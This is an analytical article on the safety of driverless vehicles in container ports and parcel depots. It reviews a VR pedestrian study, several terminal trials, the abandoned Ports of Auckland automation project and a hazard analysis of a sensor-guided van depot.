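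Even good sensors can't detect a person they have no line of sight to. Suppose someone walking at 1.4 m/s steps out from behind a stack of containers, 2 metres from the path of a truck that is 13 metres away, and reaches that path 1.4 seconds later. A truck braking at 3 m/s² from 30 km/h would still be moving at about 15 km/h when it hit them, even if it began reacting as soon as they appeared. From 20 km/h, it would stop 5 metres short. At a blind corner, the operator can do more by moving the stack back, closing the crossing or lowering the speed limit than by buying a longer-range sensor.

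### Pedestrians in a virtual port

Ports can't safely use real trucks in experiments on how people on foot behave around driverless ones, so Che, Wong and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*. They recruited 33 people aged 20 to 28 from a university, most of them postgraduates. Nearly three quarters had studied or worked in maritime or transport fields, but none were port workers because the researchers could not get access to any.

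Each participant wore a headset and used handheld controllers to cross a virtual road 10 metres wide, with containers on both sides. Eleven driverless vehicles came past at constant speed, with gaps of 3 to 8 seconds between them. The participant had to let the first vehicle pass and then choose a gap. Across eight scenarios, the researchers varied the weather, day or night, the size of the vehicles, and whether containers blocked the view. In half of the scenarios, participants had 40 seconds to cross, with a visible countdown and an audible alert every 10 seconds.

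Time pressure had the clearest effect on the choice of gap. Participants in a hurry accepted shorter gaps (*p* < 0.001). The model's coefficient for time pressure is −0.135, which means the gaps were about 13 per cent shorter if the model uses a logarithmic scale, as the size of its errors suggests. On the same assumption, participants waited for gaps about 12 per cent longer when the vehicles were large (9.5 metres long and 4.1 metres high) than when they were the size of a car. Participants also chose longer gaps in rain, fog and darkness.

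A longer gap did not always give pedestrians a larger safety margin, which Che and colleagues measured as the time between a pedestrian clearing the point of conflict and the vehicle reaching it. The margin appeared shorter with large vehicles, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.098). When containers blocked the view, participants hesitated for longer before stepping out, yet their margin was about half a second shorter, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to nearly one second.

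The finding that blocked views reduced the safety margin is weaker than it looks. Che and colleagues programmed the vehicles to detect pedestrians later when containers stood in the way, so part of the reduction follows from that assumption. The result was also barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). The paper's four models contain 88 effects, and about four would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone if none were real. Che and colleagues also argue that hurrying reduced the safety margin, but in their model that effect is indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.335).

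The design also limits the conclusions, because participants saw eight of the 48 possible combinations of the five factors. That is enough to estimate each factor's average effect if the factors don't interact much, but not to establish whether a hurried worker is in particular danger in fog or beside a blocked view, which is what a port would most want to know.

The study also gives no evidence about how well real trucks detect people. The virtual vehicles began braking when a pedestrian was 9 metres ahead on a clear day, falling to 5 metres in fog at night. Che and colleagues based those distances on how far away participants could read a printed chart in the headset. A truck braking at 3 m/s² can stop within 9 metres only if it is travelling at about 26 km/h or less, and within 5 metres only if it is travelling below 20 km/h. A lidar would normally detect a person from much further away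 in clear air.

Participants could not be hurt in virtual reality, so they may have taken risks they would avoid on a quay, or been less frightened by a large truck. They also had to cross, whereas many terminals forbid walking in the lanes. A worker who has seen the trucks stop every time for a year may start to rely on it and step out sooner, but eight crossings can't show this, and only records from a working terminal could.

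Che and colleagues suggest building slack into schedules so that people needn't hurry, putting cameras at blind corners, and using devices that let trucks locate workers. They still regard physically separating pedestrians from vehicles as the most effective safeguard wherever a port can manage it.

### Trials at other ports

Several other ports have tried driverless trucks in mixed traffic. *DP World Antwerp trials autonomous container transportation* (Awan, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Antwerp Gateway terminal in which one vehicle carried containers between buffer areas and storage blocks among ordinary trucks. The containers were empty and the route was fixed in advance, so the vehicle did not have to handle changing loads or do much route-finding in a busy yard. DP World presented the trial as a chance to learn, which is a fair description of so limited a test.

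At the Port of Tyne in north-east England, Oxa fitted its sensors and software to a standard terminal tractor. In early 2026 the tractor drove 140 to 150 kilometres, taking containers from the quay cranes to the stacks. External lights showed crane operators when it was in a safe state and would not move during a lift. Jackson reports that it worked among the port's normal traffic without special segregation. Awan (2026) is more cautious, describing a demonstration "in a controlled area" in *P-CAL project demonstrates autonomous logistics in live port environment*. Operating several vehicles alongside people was left for the next phase. The system included remote driving as a fallback, and the cost was £1.6 million, according to Zenzic's *P-CAL Case Study*. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for entries into the AGV area, 145 kilometres without an incident rules out only rates above about one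 every 48 kilometres.

Hutchison's local trust put six autonomous trucks into service alongside conventional vehicles at Hong Kong's Terminal 4 in April 2026, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong’s First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026). Like the trucks at Felixstowe, they have no cab, so nobody can climb in and drive one away if it breaks down in a lane. Someone has to move it remotely or walk out to it among moving trucks. Technicians also enter fenced AGV areas on foot, but there the control system can order all the other vehicles to stay away, which it can't do in mixed traffic.

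The longest of the four European and Asian trials was at Wilhelmshaven in Germany, where the terminal operator EUROGATE and the Swiss company Embotech tested a driverless tractor for six months. The tractor worked without satellite positioning on both the quay and land sides, near rail cranes, conventional vehicles and staff. EVMagz reports that the companies "successfully validated" all 18 use cases they had defined beforehand and consider the system ready for continuous service.

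A use case is a task, such as reversing into position or lining up under a quay crane, and it is validated when the tractor performs it to the testers' satisfaction. This is a useful acceptance test, because a system that can't line up under a crane isn't worth buying. But the companies set the tasks and judged the results themselves, and a pass doesn't show how often the tractor fails. Even if it had performed one manoeuvre 100 times without a fault, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 30 failures a day in a fleet making 1,000 such manoeuvres daily.

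A list written in advance also leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee, and human drivers often do unexpected things. Six months in a working terminal should have produced better evidence than the list, including how far the tractor drove, how often it braked hard for someone and how often a person had to take over. The companies' announcement, as EVMagz reports it, gives none of those numbers.

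## Ports of Auckland: an automation project abandoned

Ports of Auckland, which Auckland Council owns, decided in 2016 to automate part of its Fergusson container terminal while ships and trucks kept using it. Rotterdam and Hamburg had introduced AGVs on sites laid out for them, but Auckland had no spare land and had to test driverless machines next to a working yard. In June 2022 a new board cancelled the project and wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for software and the guidance system, according to interest.co.nz. The driverless machines had injured nobody, but they had hit containers at least twice, and an outside review had found that the project could not make a robust safety case.

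*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) traces the plan to 2015, when the port lost a court case over extending a wharf into the harbour and looked for ways to fit more containers onto its existing land. The dockers' section of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) commissioned the report, which gives the target as 1.6 to 1.7 million 20-foot container units a year, up from 900,000.

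The port chose to automate its straddle carriers. A straddle carrier is a tall frame on wheels that drives over a container, lifts it between its legs and takes it to a stack or a truck. The port ordered 27 driverless ones from the company that is now Konecranes. They could stack containers four high, one higher than the manual carriers could. The driverless carriers were to work in the yard and load trucks, while human drivers kept the more complicated work under the quay cranes.

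### Dividing a working terminal

The first phase began in June 2020. By September a mixed fleet of 27 driverless and 24 manned carriers had served 26 ships, according to PortNews' *Milestone Konecranes automation project goes live at Ports of Auckland* (2020). The driverless carriers worked in the north of the terminal and the manned ones in the south.

Both manned and driverless carriers handled each container moving between a ship and a truck, so Konecranes and the port set up an interchange area where one kind of carrier left containers for the other. They also fitted the manned carriers with extra safety controls linked to the software that directed the driverless ones. On the land side, Ports of Auckland's *Automation and Capacity Project* (2018) describes gates and fences to keep truck drivers and driverless carriers apart.

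A geofence surrounded the automated area. In RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, port spokesperson Matt Ball said that it ran on a different system from the one that drove the carriers, and that the port had tested it more rigorously. This separation is sensible because, if an independent geofence reliably stops carriers from leaving, people outside are safe even when the driving software makes errors, and the port can keep correcting that software.

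However, the geofence has to trigger early enough for a carrier to stop before the line. Newsroom's *Furious Phil Goff on a future without port omation* gives the carriers' speed as 22 km/h. Braking at an illustrative 1 m/s², a carrier would need about 19 metres to stop from that speed, so the geofence would have to trigger at least that far inside the line. It would also rely on the carrier's measured position, and one positioning error could defeat both systems if they shared sensors. The port has not published enough detail to rule that out.

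### November 2020: over a low wall

In early November 2020 the port took the driverless carriers offline for an urgent software fix, according to Haworth and Smith. On a weekend later that month, one of them failed to make a left turn. Ball told RNZ that the system "became overloaded" and the machine went straight ahead, over a low retaining wall and into a container, where it stopped. He did not explain what had overloaded the system or mention a positioning fault.

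An empty carrier weighs about 70 tonnes. At 22 km/h it has as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 150 km/h, so a low wall would do little to stop it. The port has not disclosed how fast this carrier was going.

Ball said that the machine had not endangered anyone, because the geofence would have kept it inside the enclosure. He described the accident as roughly what the port expected while it was still testing and improving the system. But the automated yard had been serving ships for months, so the port was finding these faults during commercial work. The geofence could not protect anyone inside it, such as a technician walking to a broken-down carrier.

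The port stopped all 27 machines and notified WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace regulator. It updated the software and planned to test the update before deciding on a restart.

Workers gave a less reassuring account. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on the driverless carriers, told the ITF's researchers that the carriers made small "unprogrammed movements" and that the testing was too weak to give any real assurance. Haworth and Smith also report that drivers of manned carriers were afraid to work near the driverless ones. These recollections come from a report that a union federation commissioned, and they don't include dates or distances. But they concern the people nearest the boundary, whom the port's statements about the enclosure barely mention.

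In February 2021 the Maritime Union of New Zealand reported that a stack had tipped over and jammed under a carrier's lifting frame. The union blamed yard software that allowed 40-foot containers on top of 20-foot ones (Maritime Union of New Zealand, 2021). A 40-foot container rests on its corners, so a single 20-foot container can support only one end of it. If the union was right, a carrier could have driven without error and still caused the collapse, because the software had told it to put the container in the wrong place.

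### The missing safety case

The most detailed public assessment of the project's safety came from a port-wide review that Auckland Council and the port commissioned after a worker died during ship work. CHASNZ, a charitable trust that works on construction safety, began the review in October 2020 and delivered its report on 26 March 2021 (CHASNZ, 2021).

CHASNZ was impressed by the approach to automation. The project team showed the reviewers a number of safety controls, and the reviewers accepted that safety had been a priority. But they concluded that the project was "unable to make a robust safety case" for developing and operating the driverless carriers.

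The two findings are compatible. A list of controls shows what the engineers have installed, but a safety case must also show that the controls cover every serious hazard, that each one is reliable enough, and that no single fault can disable several of them. CHASNZ found that the project lacked a safety assurance framework, a plan for who will produce this evidence, how, and at what stage.

An outside specialist had started but not finished a bow-tie analysis, which CHASNZ judged to be fairly high-level. A bow-tie analysis is a diagram with a dangerous event at the centre, such as a carrier leaving its route. The causes and the barriers against them are on one side, and the consequences and the barriers that limit them are on the other. Reports by the accounting firm KPMG were limited in scope and not technical. CHASNZ recommended that the board ask for a safety case, a hazard and operability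 study or something similar. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each flow or action came late, twice or not at all.

CHASNZ did not work to evidential standards in its review, which covered the port's safety management in general. It found that nobody had shown the carriers were safe enough, but it did not find that they were dangerous.

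In AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation*, the port said it was confident the system was safe but agreed to complete a safety assurance review before extending automation to the whole terminal. It also required agreed levels of productivity in the automated yard and stability in the software, and staff who were trained and ready. According to the NZ Herald, the council asked in April 2021 to see the completed assurance framework before the full roll-out.

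### June 2021: a container hits a stack

At about 3 a.m. on 17 June 2021, a driverless carrier knocked the container it was carrying into a stacked one. The port blamed a software fault, according to Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* (2021), and again gave no further detail.

The port said that the geofence had kept everyone out of danger, but that a repeat could put people at risk. It called this "a very small possibility" and suspended automated operations anyway. It did not say how this could happen. It may have had a falling container in mind, because a geofence stops a machine at the boundary but not a container that the machine pushes off a stack. A container falling from the top of a stack four high, about 10 metres up, could land beyond the boundary, where a driver may be waiting.

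The Maritime Union agreed with the suspension. In RNZ's *Auckland port's controversial automation system paused after another crash* (2021), its national secretary, Craig Harrison, gave management credit for the decision. He also said that a loaded carrier weighs more than 100 tonnes and that the union knew little beyond the fact that a collision had happened. The port said it remained committed to full automation, but in Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Automation project at Ports of Auckland requires intervention* (2021), Harrison suggested abandoning the project or scaling it back and called for an independent investigation.

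Before restarting, the port wanted to investigate the risk fully and put any necessary controls in place. It enlarged the manual yard and kept a smaller automated area for testing. Under a revised plan, which Haworth and Smith quote from officials' briefings to ministers, the port would first add selected container moves in a larger test area, then automate the northern berth, and finally the whole terminal. According to a project review, late March 2022 was realistic for the last stage. The chief executive, Wayne Thompson, told councillors that "safety will trump speed", according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland appears to enter new era with council union*. The port began the second stage in mid-January 2022 but missed the March date.

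### Why integration was the hard part

When the port cancelled the project, it described the work as integrating several vendors, machines and software applications into an operation with target productivity and "the necessary level of system safety assurance", but it did not define that level. System safety assurance generally means showing, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe, including the links between its parts and the people who work with it. Evidence about each part is necessary but not sufficient.

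A handover in the interchange area illustrates the problem. The terminal's planning software chooses a container, and the equipment control system sends a driverless carrier to fetch it. The carrier sets the container down in the interchange area and reports that the job is complete. The control system then lets a manned carrier in to collect it. The driverless carrier's software might report "complete" when the lifting frame releases the container, while the control system treats "complete" as meaning that the carrier has driven away. The control system would then let a driver in while the 70-tonne driverless carrier was still there, even though each program met its own specification and passed its own tests.

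This example is hypothetical, and no public account traces either collision to a misunderstanding between suppliers' programs. The example does show why somebody has to be responsible for the connections between suppliers' systems. That party must write down what every message means, decide what each machine does if a message arrives late, and test the systems together. It must also repeat the relevant tests whenever a supplier changes its software, since an update that improves the carrier may alter the timing on which the control system relies.

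Haworth and Smith report that testing involved no more than six driverless carriers at a time. Six carriers form 15 pairs that might get in each other's way, while 27 form 351. A control system that easily handles six carriers may fall behind with 27, so that its instructions reach them late.

The terminal's early record gave little reassurance that expansion would be safe. According to Haworth and Smith, the automated yard had served 80 ships and exchanged about 50,000 containers by March 2021. It had also had at least one collision, the one in November. One collision is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, a terminal handling half a million containers a year would have about ten such collisions annually, before allowing for the extra traffic of a full fleet.

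RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022) reports that Roger Gray, the chief executive who announced the cancellation, also pointed to the difficulty of combining various systems into one model on a site already in use. A port that builds a new terminal can run the combined system for months without customers, whereas Auckland had to give up yard space for every test, and any fault delayed ships.

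### Cancellation and the Binns review

Before ending the project in June 2022, the board commissioned two independent assessments. Both advised that the system needed much more time and money, but neither could confidently estimate how much. The board cited continuing delays, poor performance and uncertain cost. It did not announce that the system had failed a safety assessment, and no completed safety assurance review appears to be public. The port kept its new wharf and cranes and planned to convert the tall driverless carriers for human drivers, according to Newsroom.

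At the mayor's request, the board then asked Mark Binns, an infrastructure executive, to review how the port had governed the project. The published report is two and a half pages long, so it omits the evidence for most of its findings. Binns mainly criticised how the port had made decisions, but several of his findings bear on safety.

The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022) reports that Binns found the risk assessment in the business case weak and considered the missing analysis of IT risks the business case's most serious shortcoming. The NZ Herald reports that he found the contract contained no adequate guarantees of software performance and left the port with the risk of integrating the software with its own systems. The chosen vendor had advised the port since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the solution it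 later supplied. The project team worked in isolation, with too few trusted experts from the rest of the business.

An operator that carries the integration risk needs people who can judge the integrated system, and according to Binns, Auckland did not give its project team enough of them. He also found that someone had changed vital test criteria, which made the acceptance tests easier to pass, and he could not establish why. Haworth and Smith, who quote this finding, treat it as a sign that management ignored workers' warnings. There can be good reasons to change a test, such as an unrealistic criterion, but if the reason isn't recorded, a pass is weak evidence for a safety case because nobody can tell which risk the port decided to accept.

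Liz Coutts, who chaired the former board, and Tony Gibson, the chief executive who had championed automation, rejected the review. According to Haworth and Smith, they said the project could have succeeded and blamed Covid and the attitude of workers. Gibson also told Newsroom that the mayor, Phil Goff, had undermined the company with repeated public criticism. Coutts warned that without automation the port would reach capacity sooner, and that moving imports to Auckland from other New Zealand ports would raise transport costs and emissions.

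Haworth and Smith reply that other New Zealand ports had Covid and unionised workforces without comparable trouble, and that Auckland's container volumes were falling before the pandemic. This is persuasive about the port's general decline but less so about the software, because no other port in the comparison was trying to bring in overseas specialists to finish a system like this one. Haworth and Smith acknowledge that closed borders made that difficult. Covid may well explain part of the delay, but not why the 2016 contract lacked adequate guarantees.

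Binns did not settle whether the board should have cancelled the project because that was outside his scope, but he called the decision understandable, according to Forkliftaction's *Lessons from automation failure* (2022).

### The federation's report and the port's deaths

Three workers died at the port between 2018 and 2022, and accounts of the automation project often mention them. No driverless machine was involved:

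- In August 2018 a manned straddle carrier tipped over during a U-turn and killed its driver, according to WorkSafe's *Court Summary*.
- In August 2020 a container fell from a crane during ship work, as the New Zealand District Court's *Maritime New Zealand v Port of Auckland Limited* (2023) records.
- In April 2022 a crane lowered a container onto a stevedore aboard a ship, according to TAIC, the country's transport accident investigator.

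Haworth and Smith argue that automation was indirectly linked to the deaths, though they agree that automated machinery did not directly cause them. The automated yard usually ran at less than half its capacity, so the manual yard was often full or overfull, and management pressed drivers there to go faster. Injuries that kept people off work tripled between 2018 and 2021.

The argument is plausible for the later injuries but fits the first death poorly. In August 2018 the port was still assembling and testing the driverless carriers, nearly two years before they entered service, so their slowness could not yet have put pressure on drivers. Construction for the project had already reduced the terminal's capacity by about a fifth that year, which may have contributed. WorkSafe's case concerned more immediate failings, including a bonus scheme that rewarded productivity without promoting stable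 driving and a failure to monitor tipping alarms effectively.

The tripling of injuries also coincided with staff shortages and the pandemic, and Haworth and Smith do not separate these causes. They still identify a hazard that a safety case for the driverless carriers alone would miss. When the automated half of a terminal slows or stops, its containers go to the human drivers in the other half, so the safety case needs to limit how much extra work those drivers can take.

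## A parcel depot steered by its own sensors

At Auckland, reviewers found a list of safety controls but no finished analysis linking them to hazards. In March 2026 Pandey and colleagues published such an analysis for a parcel depot. In their prototype, sensors on the building track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each delivery van its path ten times a second. The analysis is a desk study, with component analysis and hardware tests still to come. However, it gives enough of its assumptions and ratings for an outsider to check them.

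Drivers at a parcel depot lose a lot of time moving vans between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks. With the proposed system, a driver would leave an empty van in a drop-off zone and later collect a loaded one from a pick-up zone. The vans would make every trip in between by themselves, at up to 15 mph (24 km/h) and without satellite positioning.

### Van, building and people

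The design has three subsystems. The van keeps its factory brakes, steering and throttle. Engineers add a short-range radar and camera, a radio, and a control unit that drives the van along the path it receives. The control unit stops the van by itself if the on-board sensors detect something within stopping distance, if contact with the building fails or lags by more than 3 seconds, or if the van develops a serious fault.

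Lidar and cameras cover the building's whole floor and are connected to one server. They must detect every vehicle and pedestrian at all times, along with unidentified objects, fire and smoke. The server predicts where everyone will be and plans a safe manoeuvre for each van. Some sensors are mounted high enough to cover the areas behind parked vans, so the server can track a worker whom no van's radar could detect. The trucks at Felixstowe carry their own sensors and may not have this advantage.

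The prediction requirement is ambitious because it covers the future positions of pedestrians as well as vans. The server plans the vans' paths but can only estimate where pedestrians will go.

The third subsystem connects people to the other two. A supervisor's dashboard shows each van's position, planned path and errors, raises an alarm when a van leaves its path, and can send an emergency stop. Drivers identify themselves through a phone app when they drop off or collect a van. Workers on the floor have emergency buttons that stop every van within 10 metres. A van travelling at 15 mph just outside that range could reach the worker in about 1.5 seconds. The analysis doesn't specify whether the button also stops vans that enter the range later.

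### Eight hazards

Pandey and colleagues asked the usual HARA questions about each function and identified eight hazards, all of which end with a van hitting a pedestrian. The right-hand column below explains each hazard in plain terms.

| Hazard | Cause | What it means on the depot floor |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Loss of on-board obstacle detection | The van does not notice a person ahead |
| H2 | Loss of braking | The van notices but cannot stop |
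| H3 | Unintended acceleration | The van speeds up without a command |
| H4 | Loss of contact with the building | The van follows an old path |
| H5 | Intermittent contact | The van follows a path planned for a scene that has changed |
| H6 | Loss of the building's sensing | The server plans a path without knowing who is in the way |
| H7 | Faulty prediction by the server | The server sends an unsafe path |
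| H8 | Emergency stop unavailable | Nobody can halt the van after a critical fault |

The list omits some hazards that a depot would have to consider, such as a van hitting a human-driven service vehicle, driving off while plugged into a charger, or moving with a loader inside.

Automated valet parking has similar hazards. The driver leaves the car at the entrance to a car park, and the system drives it to a bay. *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, published in 2023 by the German car industry association (VDA), sets requirements for systems in which the car park guides the car. Before it moves, the car has to check that its doors, windows and boot are closed, that it is not plugged into a charger and, if possible, that nobody is inside. If someone opens a door, presses a pedal or holds the steering wheel, the car stops and abandons the trip. A parcel depot needs such checks at least as much,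 because loaders climb in and out of the vans. The depot van already reports the status of its doors to the building, but none of the safety goals is based on that information.

VDA also guards against sending a correct path to the wrong car. The car flashes its indicators in a code that the car park's cameras can read, and safety messages work only after the car and the car park have matched the code. Pandey and colleagues require the server to check that each new van meets their technical requirements, but they don't list mistaken identity as a hazard.

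### Six safety goals and their ratings

The analysts then set six safety goals and rated each one under different conditions. "Slow" means below 10 mph and "fast" means 10 to 25 mph. "Controlled" means the depot restricts people's access to the areas where vans drive, and "uncontrolled" means people can walk anywhere.

| Goal | Slow, controlled | Fast, controlled | Fast, uncontrolled | Who must meet it |
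|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG1: independent on-board system detects obstacles within stopping distance and avoids collisions | QM | QM | B | Van |
| SG2: brakes bring the van to an immediate full stop and survive any single failure | QM | QM | B | Van |
| SG3: speed and acceleration stay within set limits | A | A | C | Van |
| SG4: radio contact is robust and continuously monitored | QM | QM | A | Building and van |
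| SG5: building's sensors detect fixed and moving obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C | Building |
| SG6: emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C | Building |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a depot could start with slow vans and controlled access, where ordinary quality management or ASIL A is enough. It could then raise the speed, and only later let people mix with fast vans. This order is sensible because each step requires more of the equipment than the one before.

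The ratings are hard to reproduce because the analysis doesn't give the severity, exposure and controllability classes behind them. Pandey and colleagues attribute the ASIL C ratings to life-threatening injuries, high exposure and low controllability. The top classes on all three scales add up to 10, which gives ASIL D, so at least one class must be a step lower. They also base the severity on an impact at 25 mph, although the depot's limit is 15 mph. A van could reach 25 mph if its speed limiter failed, but that speed would result from a fault, not normal operation.

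The table also omits the case of vans moving slowly among people. A depot that started with the cheapest option would face this case if someone left a gate open. Depending on the classes chosen, its rating could plausibly range from ASIL A (S1, E3, C3) to ASIL C (S2, E4, C3).

VDA's ratings give some idea of what that missing column might contain, because they apply to cars that travel at no more than 10 km/h and may share the car park with pedestrians. VDA rates the speed limiter ASIL C and the car's check that it still has permission to drive ASIL B. The car park's duty to prevent collisions has Safety Integrity Level 2. VDA presents these ratings as guidelines for manufacturers to compare with their own analyses, but the ratings suggest that low speed alone does not reduce the requirements to QM.

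### Three seconds without contact

Pandey and colleagues justify the 3-second limit on lost contact by stating that the on-board sensors have a range of 10 metres and that a van at 15 mph covers this distance in 3 seconds. But 15 mph is 6.7 metres per second, so the van would cover about 20 metres. Their figure would be right at 7.5 mph.

The calculation also leaves out braking, which begins only after the 3 seconds. Braking at an assumed 4 m/s² adds 5.6 metres, so the van travels almost 26 metres before it stops.

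The aim seems to be for a van that loses guidance to stop within the ground its sensors could cover when contact failed. To stop within a distance *d* from speed *v*, with braking *a*, it must start braking within (*d* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v*. For 10 metres at 15 mph, with a braking distance of 5.6 metres, that is (10 − 5.6)/6.7, or about 0.65 seconds.

The table gives the limit for other speeds and for harder braking. Esen and Liao (2023), of the car parts maker Denso, require the higher rate, 7 m/s², for emergency braking in a simulated valet-parking system (*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*).

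| Speed | Distance covered in 3 seconds | Longest wait, braking at 4 m/s² | Longest wait, braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 mph (10 km/h) | 8.3 m | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| 10 mph | 13.4 m | 1.7 s | 1.9 s |
| 15 mph | 20.1 m | 0.65 s | 1.0 s |
| 25 mph | 33.5 m | Cannot stop in 10 m | 0.1 s |

A 3-second limit would therefore suit vans that travel at valet-parking speed. At 15 mph the depot would need a much shorter limit or on-board sensors with a range of about 26 metres. Better brakes would not be enough, since even hard braking leaves only a second.

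### What the on-board sensors still cover

A van that has lost contact can still detect people with its radar and camera as it moves. Suppose it first detects someone standing in the lane 10 metres ahead. At 15 mph, with a half-second delay before braking at 4 m/s², it would stop after 9 metres, a metre short of the person. On a wet floor that allows only 3 m/s², it would still be moving at about 5 mph when it reached them.

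The on-board sensors are much less help when someone steps out from between parked vans. The building's sensors could have tracked that person, but they cannot send the van a warning once contact has failed. A worker walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 metres in 3 seconds, so someone well clear of the lane when contact failed could be in the middle of it before the van begins to brake.

The emergency stop may also fail when a van loses contact with the building, because the van receives the stop command by radio. A worker who presses a button could stop every van nearby except that one, which would keep driving until it detected the worker or its 3 seconds ran out.

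Pandey and colleagues also don't explain how a van would know its position during this time. If it relies on the building for that, it would have to drive 20 metres estimating its position from its wheels and steering.

### A permission that expires

VDA deals with lost contact by making the car stop unless it has recent permission to drive. The car park sends a new permission every 100 milliseconds, which sets a direction, a maximum speed, limits on how sharply the car may turn, and an expiry time. The car checks its own movement against the latest permission every 20 milliseconds and brakes as hard as it can if it exceeds a limit or the permission expires.

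The time between sensing the scene and starting to brake must be less than one second, even if the Wi-Fi fails just as a person appears. VDA allows 650 milliseconds for the car park to sense the scene and work out a permission, 30 to send it and 200 for the car to process it. That leaves 120 milliseconds of the second for driving on each permission. The time is counted from when the sensors began to measure, so a message that arrives late is already close to expiring.

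At 10 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in that second. VDA's guideline adds 1.5 metres for braking on a level surface with good grip, for a total of 4.3 metres. The depot van at 15 mph would travel six times as far. Its higher speed explains part of the difference, but even at 10 km/h, a van that began braking after 3 seconds would travel more than twice as far as VDA's car.

Expiring permissions also help with the emergency stop. To stop a car, the car park can send a permission that forbids driving. If that message never arrives, the last permission expires and the car still stops within the same second.

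Permissions that expire only work if the car and the car park agree on the time. VDA has them synchronise their clocks, and the car makes an emergency stop if a permission's expiry time is more than one second away, since that suggests the clocks have drifted apart. Pandey and colleagues require the van to react to delayed messages as well as missing ones, but don't specify how it measures the delay.

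A shorter limit would cause some unnecessary stops. At ten messages a second, a van with a 0.65-second limit brakes after missing about six in a row. If one message in ten were lost at random, such a stop would happen about once in 30 hours of driving. But messages tend to be lost in bursts, for example when a van passes behind a metal trailer or switches from one Wi-Fi access point to another. VDA therefore allows no gaps in coverage and requires cars that use Wi-Fi to support fast switching. With good coverage, a shorter limit need not delay a depot's work much.

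### The fence has no safety goal

The depot's low ratings depend on keeping people away from the vans. If the depot raises the speed but still controls access, only two of the six ratings rise, each by one level. If it then lets people in, all six rise, five of them by two levels. Access control reduces the requirements more than low speed does, but none of the six goals covers it.

The functional requirements also don't include a fence, a gate or an interlock. A depot could meet all six goals at the slow, controlled ratings and still have a door that anyone could open. In the analysis, the depot's normal traffic includes human-driven service vehicles and workers on foot, so some areas will always be mixed, such as the drop-off and pick-up zones, which drivers have to walk through.

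ISO 23374-1, the international standard for automated valet parking on which VDA based its requirements, distinguishes mixed traffic from exclusive traffic, where only vehicles under the system's control may be present. For exclusive traffic, VDA requires gates that admit only authorised vehicles and barriers around the edge to keep people out. The operator must also have a way to prevent cars from starting while someone is in the drop-off or pick-up area. These measures allow the system to have weaker object detection.

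In mixed traffic, the car also has to stay at least 1 metre from people in its direction of travel and 40 centimetres from others. VDA accepts that some collisions may still be unavoidable, for example if a pedestrian steps out from a hidden spot too late for even an attentive driver to stop.

A seventh goal for the depot might be that no van moves in a controlled area while a person is inside it. Its rating would depend on what a failure could lead to. If access control fails where vans are fast, the ratings in the uncontrolled column apply again, and three of the goals there are rated ASIL C. By that reasoning, a gate interlock used to justify the lower ratings needs a comparable rating on one of the machinery scales.

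A physical gate keeps people out of the vans' area without relying on the depot's sensors. Those sensors already track every pedestrian, so the server could instead stop the vans whenever someone entered. However, the rating for the sensors (SG5) is low in the controlled columns because something else keeps people out. Using the sensors for that job would make the argument for their low rating circular, and they would need a higher one, up to ASIL C when the vans are fast.

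### Crediting a brake that may not work

In the fast, uncontrolled scenario, on-board obstacle detection (SG1) and braking (SG2) are rated B, while the building's sensors are rated C. Pandey and colleagues explain that the van's automatic emergency braking provides some controllability even if the building does not intervene.

This argument is reasonable if the building's sensors fail, because the van can still detect a person and brake. It doesn't work if the van's own obstacle detection fails, because the control unit applies the emergency brake when it receives a signal from that system, and a failed system sends none. The argument is weaker still for a loss of braking, since automatic emergency braking uses the brakes.

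ISO 26262 is meant to prevent this kind of error by requiring analysts to rate a hazard as though the system had no safety mechanisms, then use the rating to decide how reliable those mechanisms must be. Only measures outside the system and sufficiently independent of it can lower the rating. If the credit for emergency braking lowered controllability by one class, removing that credit would raise both safety goals from ASIL B to C. In the fast, controlled scenario, they might rise from QM to A.

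That would not necessarily make the van much more expensive. After rating the hazards, engineers can divide a safety requirement between two independent parts and build each to a lower level. If the van's obstacle detection fails, the building's sensors may still detect the person and the server can order a stop. The engineers would have to show that smoke, glare or another shared cause is unlikely to make both systems fail together. They would also have to account for the 3 seconds in which the order can't reach the van.

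The backup for the brakes has to be another way of stopping the van. Pandey and colleagues list brake failure among the faults that should make the control unit stop the van, but do not say how it would do so. One option is a parking brake that the control unit can operate, but the engineers would need to test how far a loaded van travels before that brake alone stops it.

Even ASIL C would not guarantee that the sensors recognise everything in the vehicle's path, because it covers only malfunctions. In Esen and Liao's simulation, the detector usually failed to recognise animals because its training images had included none. They added a separate monitor that compared the detector's results with estimates of depth and motion. When the two did not match, the monitor raised the risk level and signalled another component, which stopped the car. In a depot, a detector might similarly fail to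 recognise a worker who is crouching beside a wheel or carrying a large parcel that hides their outline.

### Car plants, car parks and depots

Similar systems already operate in car plants, where engineers call the technology vehicle marshalling. Pandey and colleagues report that Embotech, which also tested the driverless tractor at Wilhelmshaven, has installed its system at four BMW plants in Europe. Lidar sensors in the factory ceiling locate each car to within centimetres, and a central computer sends it a 150-byte message ten times a second. That is 12 kilobits per second per car, or 1.2 megabits per second for a hundred cars, so how quickly and reliably the radio link delivers messages matters much more than its capacity.

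A system from the Finnish company Unikie has guided vehicles in real operations for Volkswagen's logistics business at Emden, Germany. According to Pandey and colleagues, it handled narrow lanes and tight parking bays without self-driving hardware on board the vehicles. Unikie develops and tests the system at a centre in Kaarina, Finland, according to the company's *Automated Driving Becomes Tangible in Gated Areas*.

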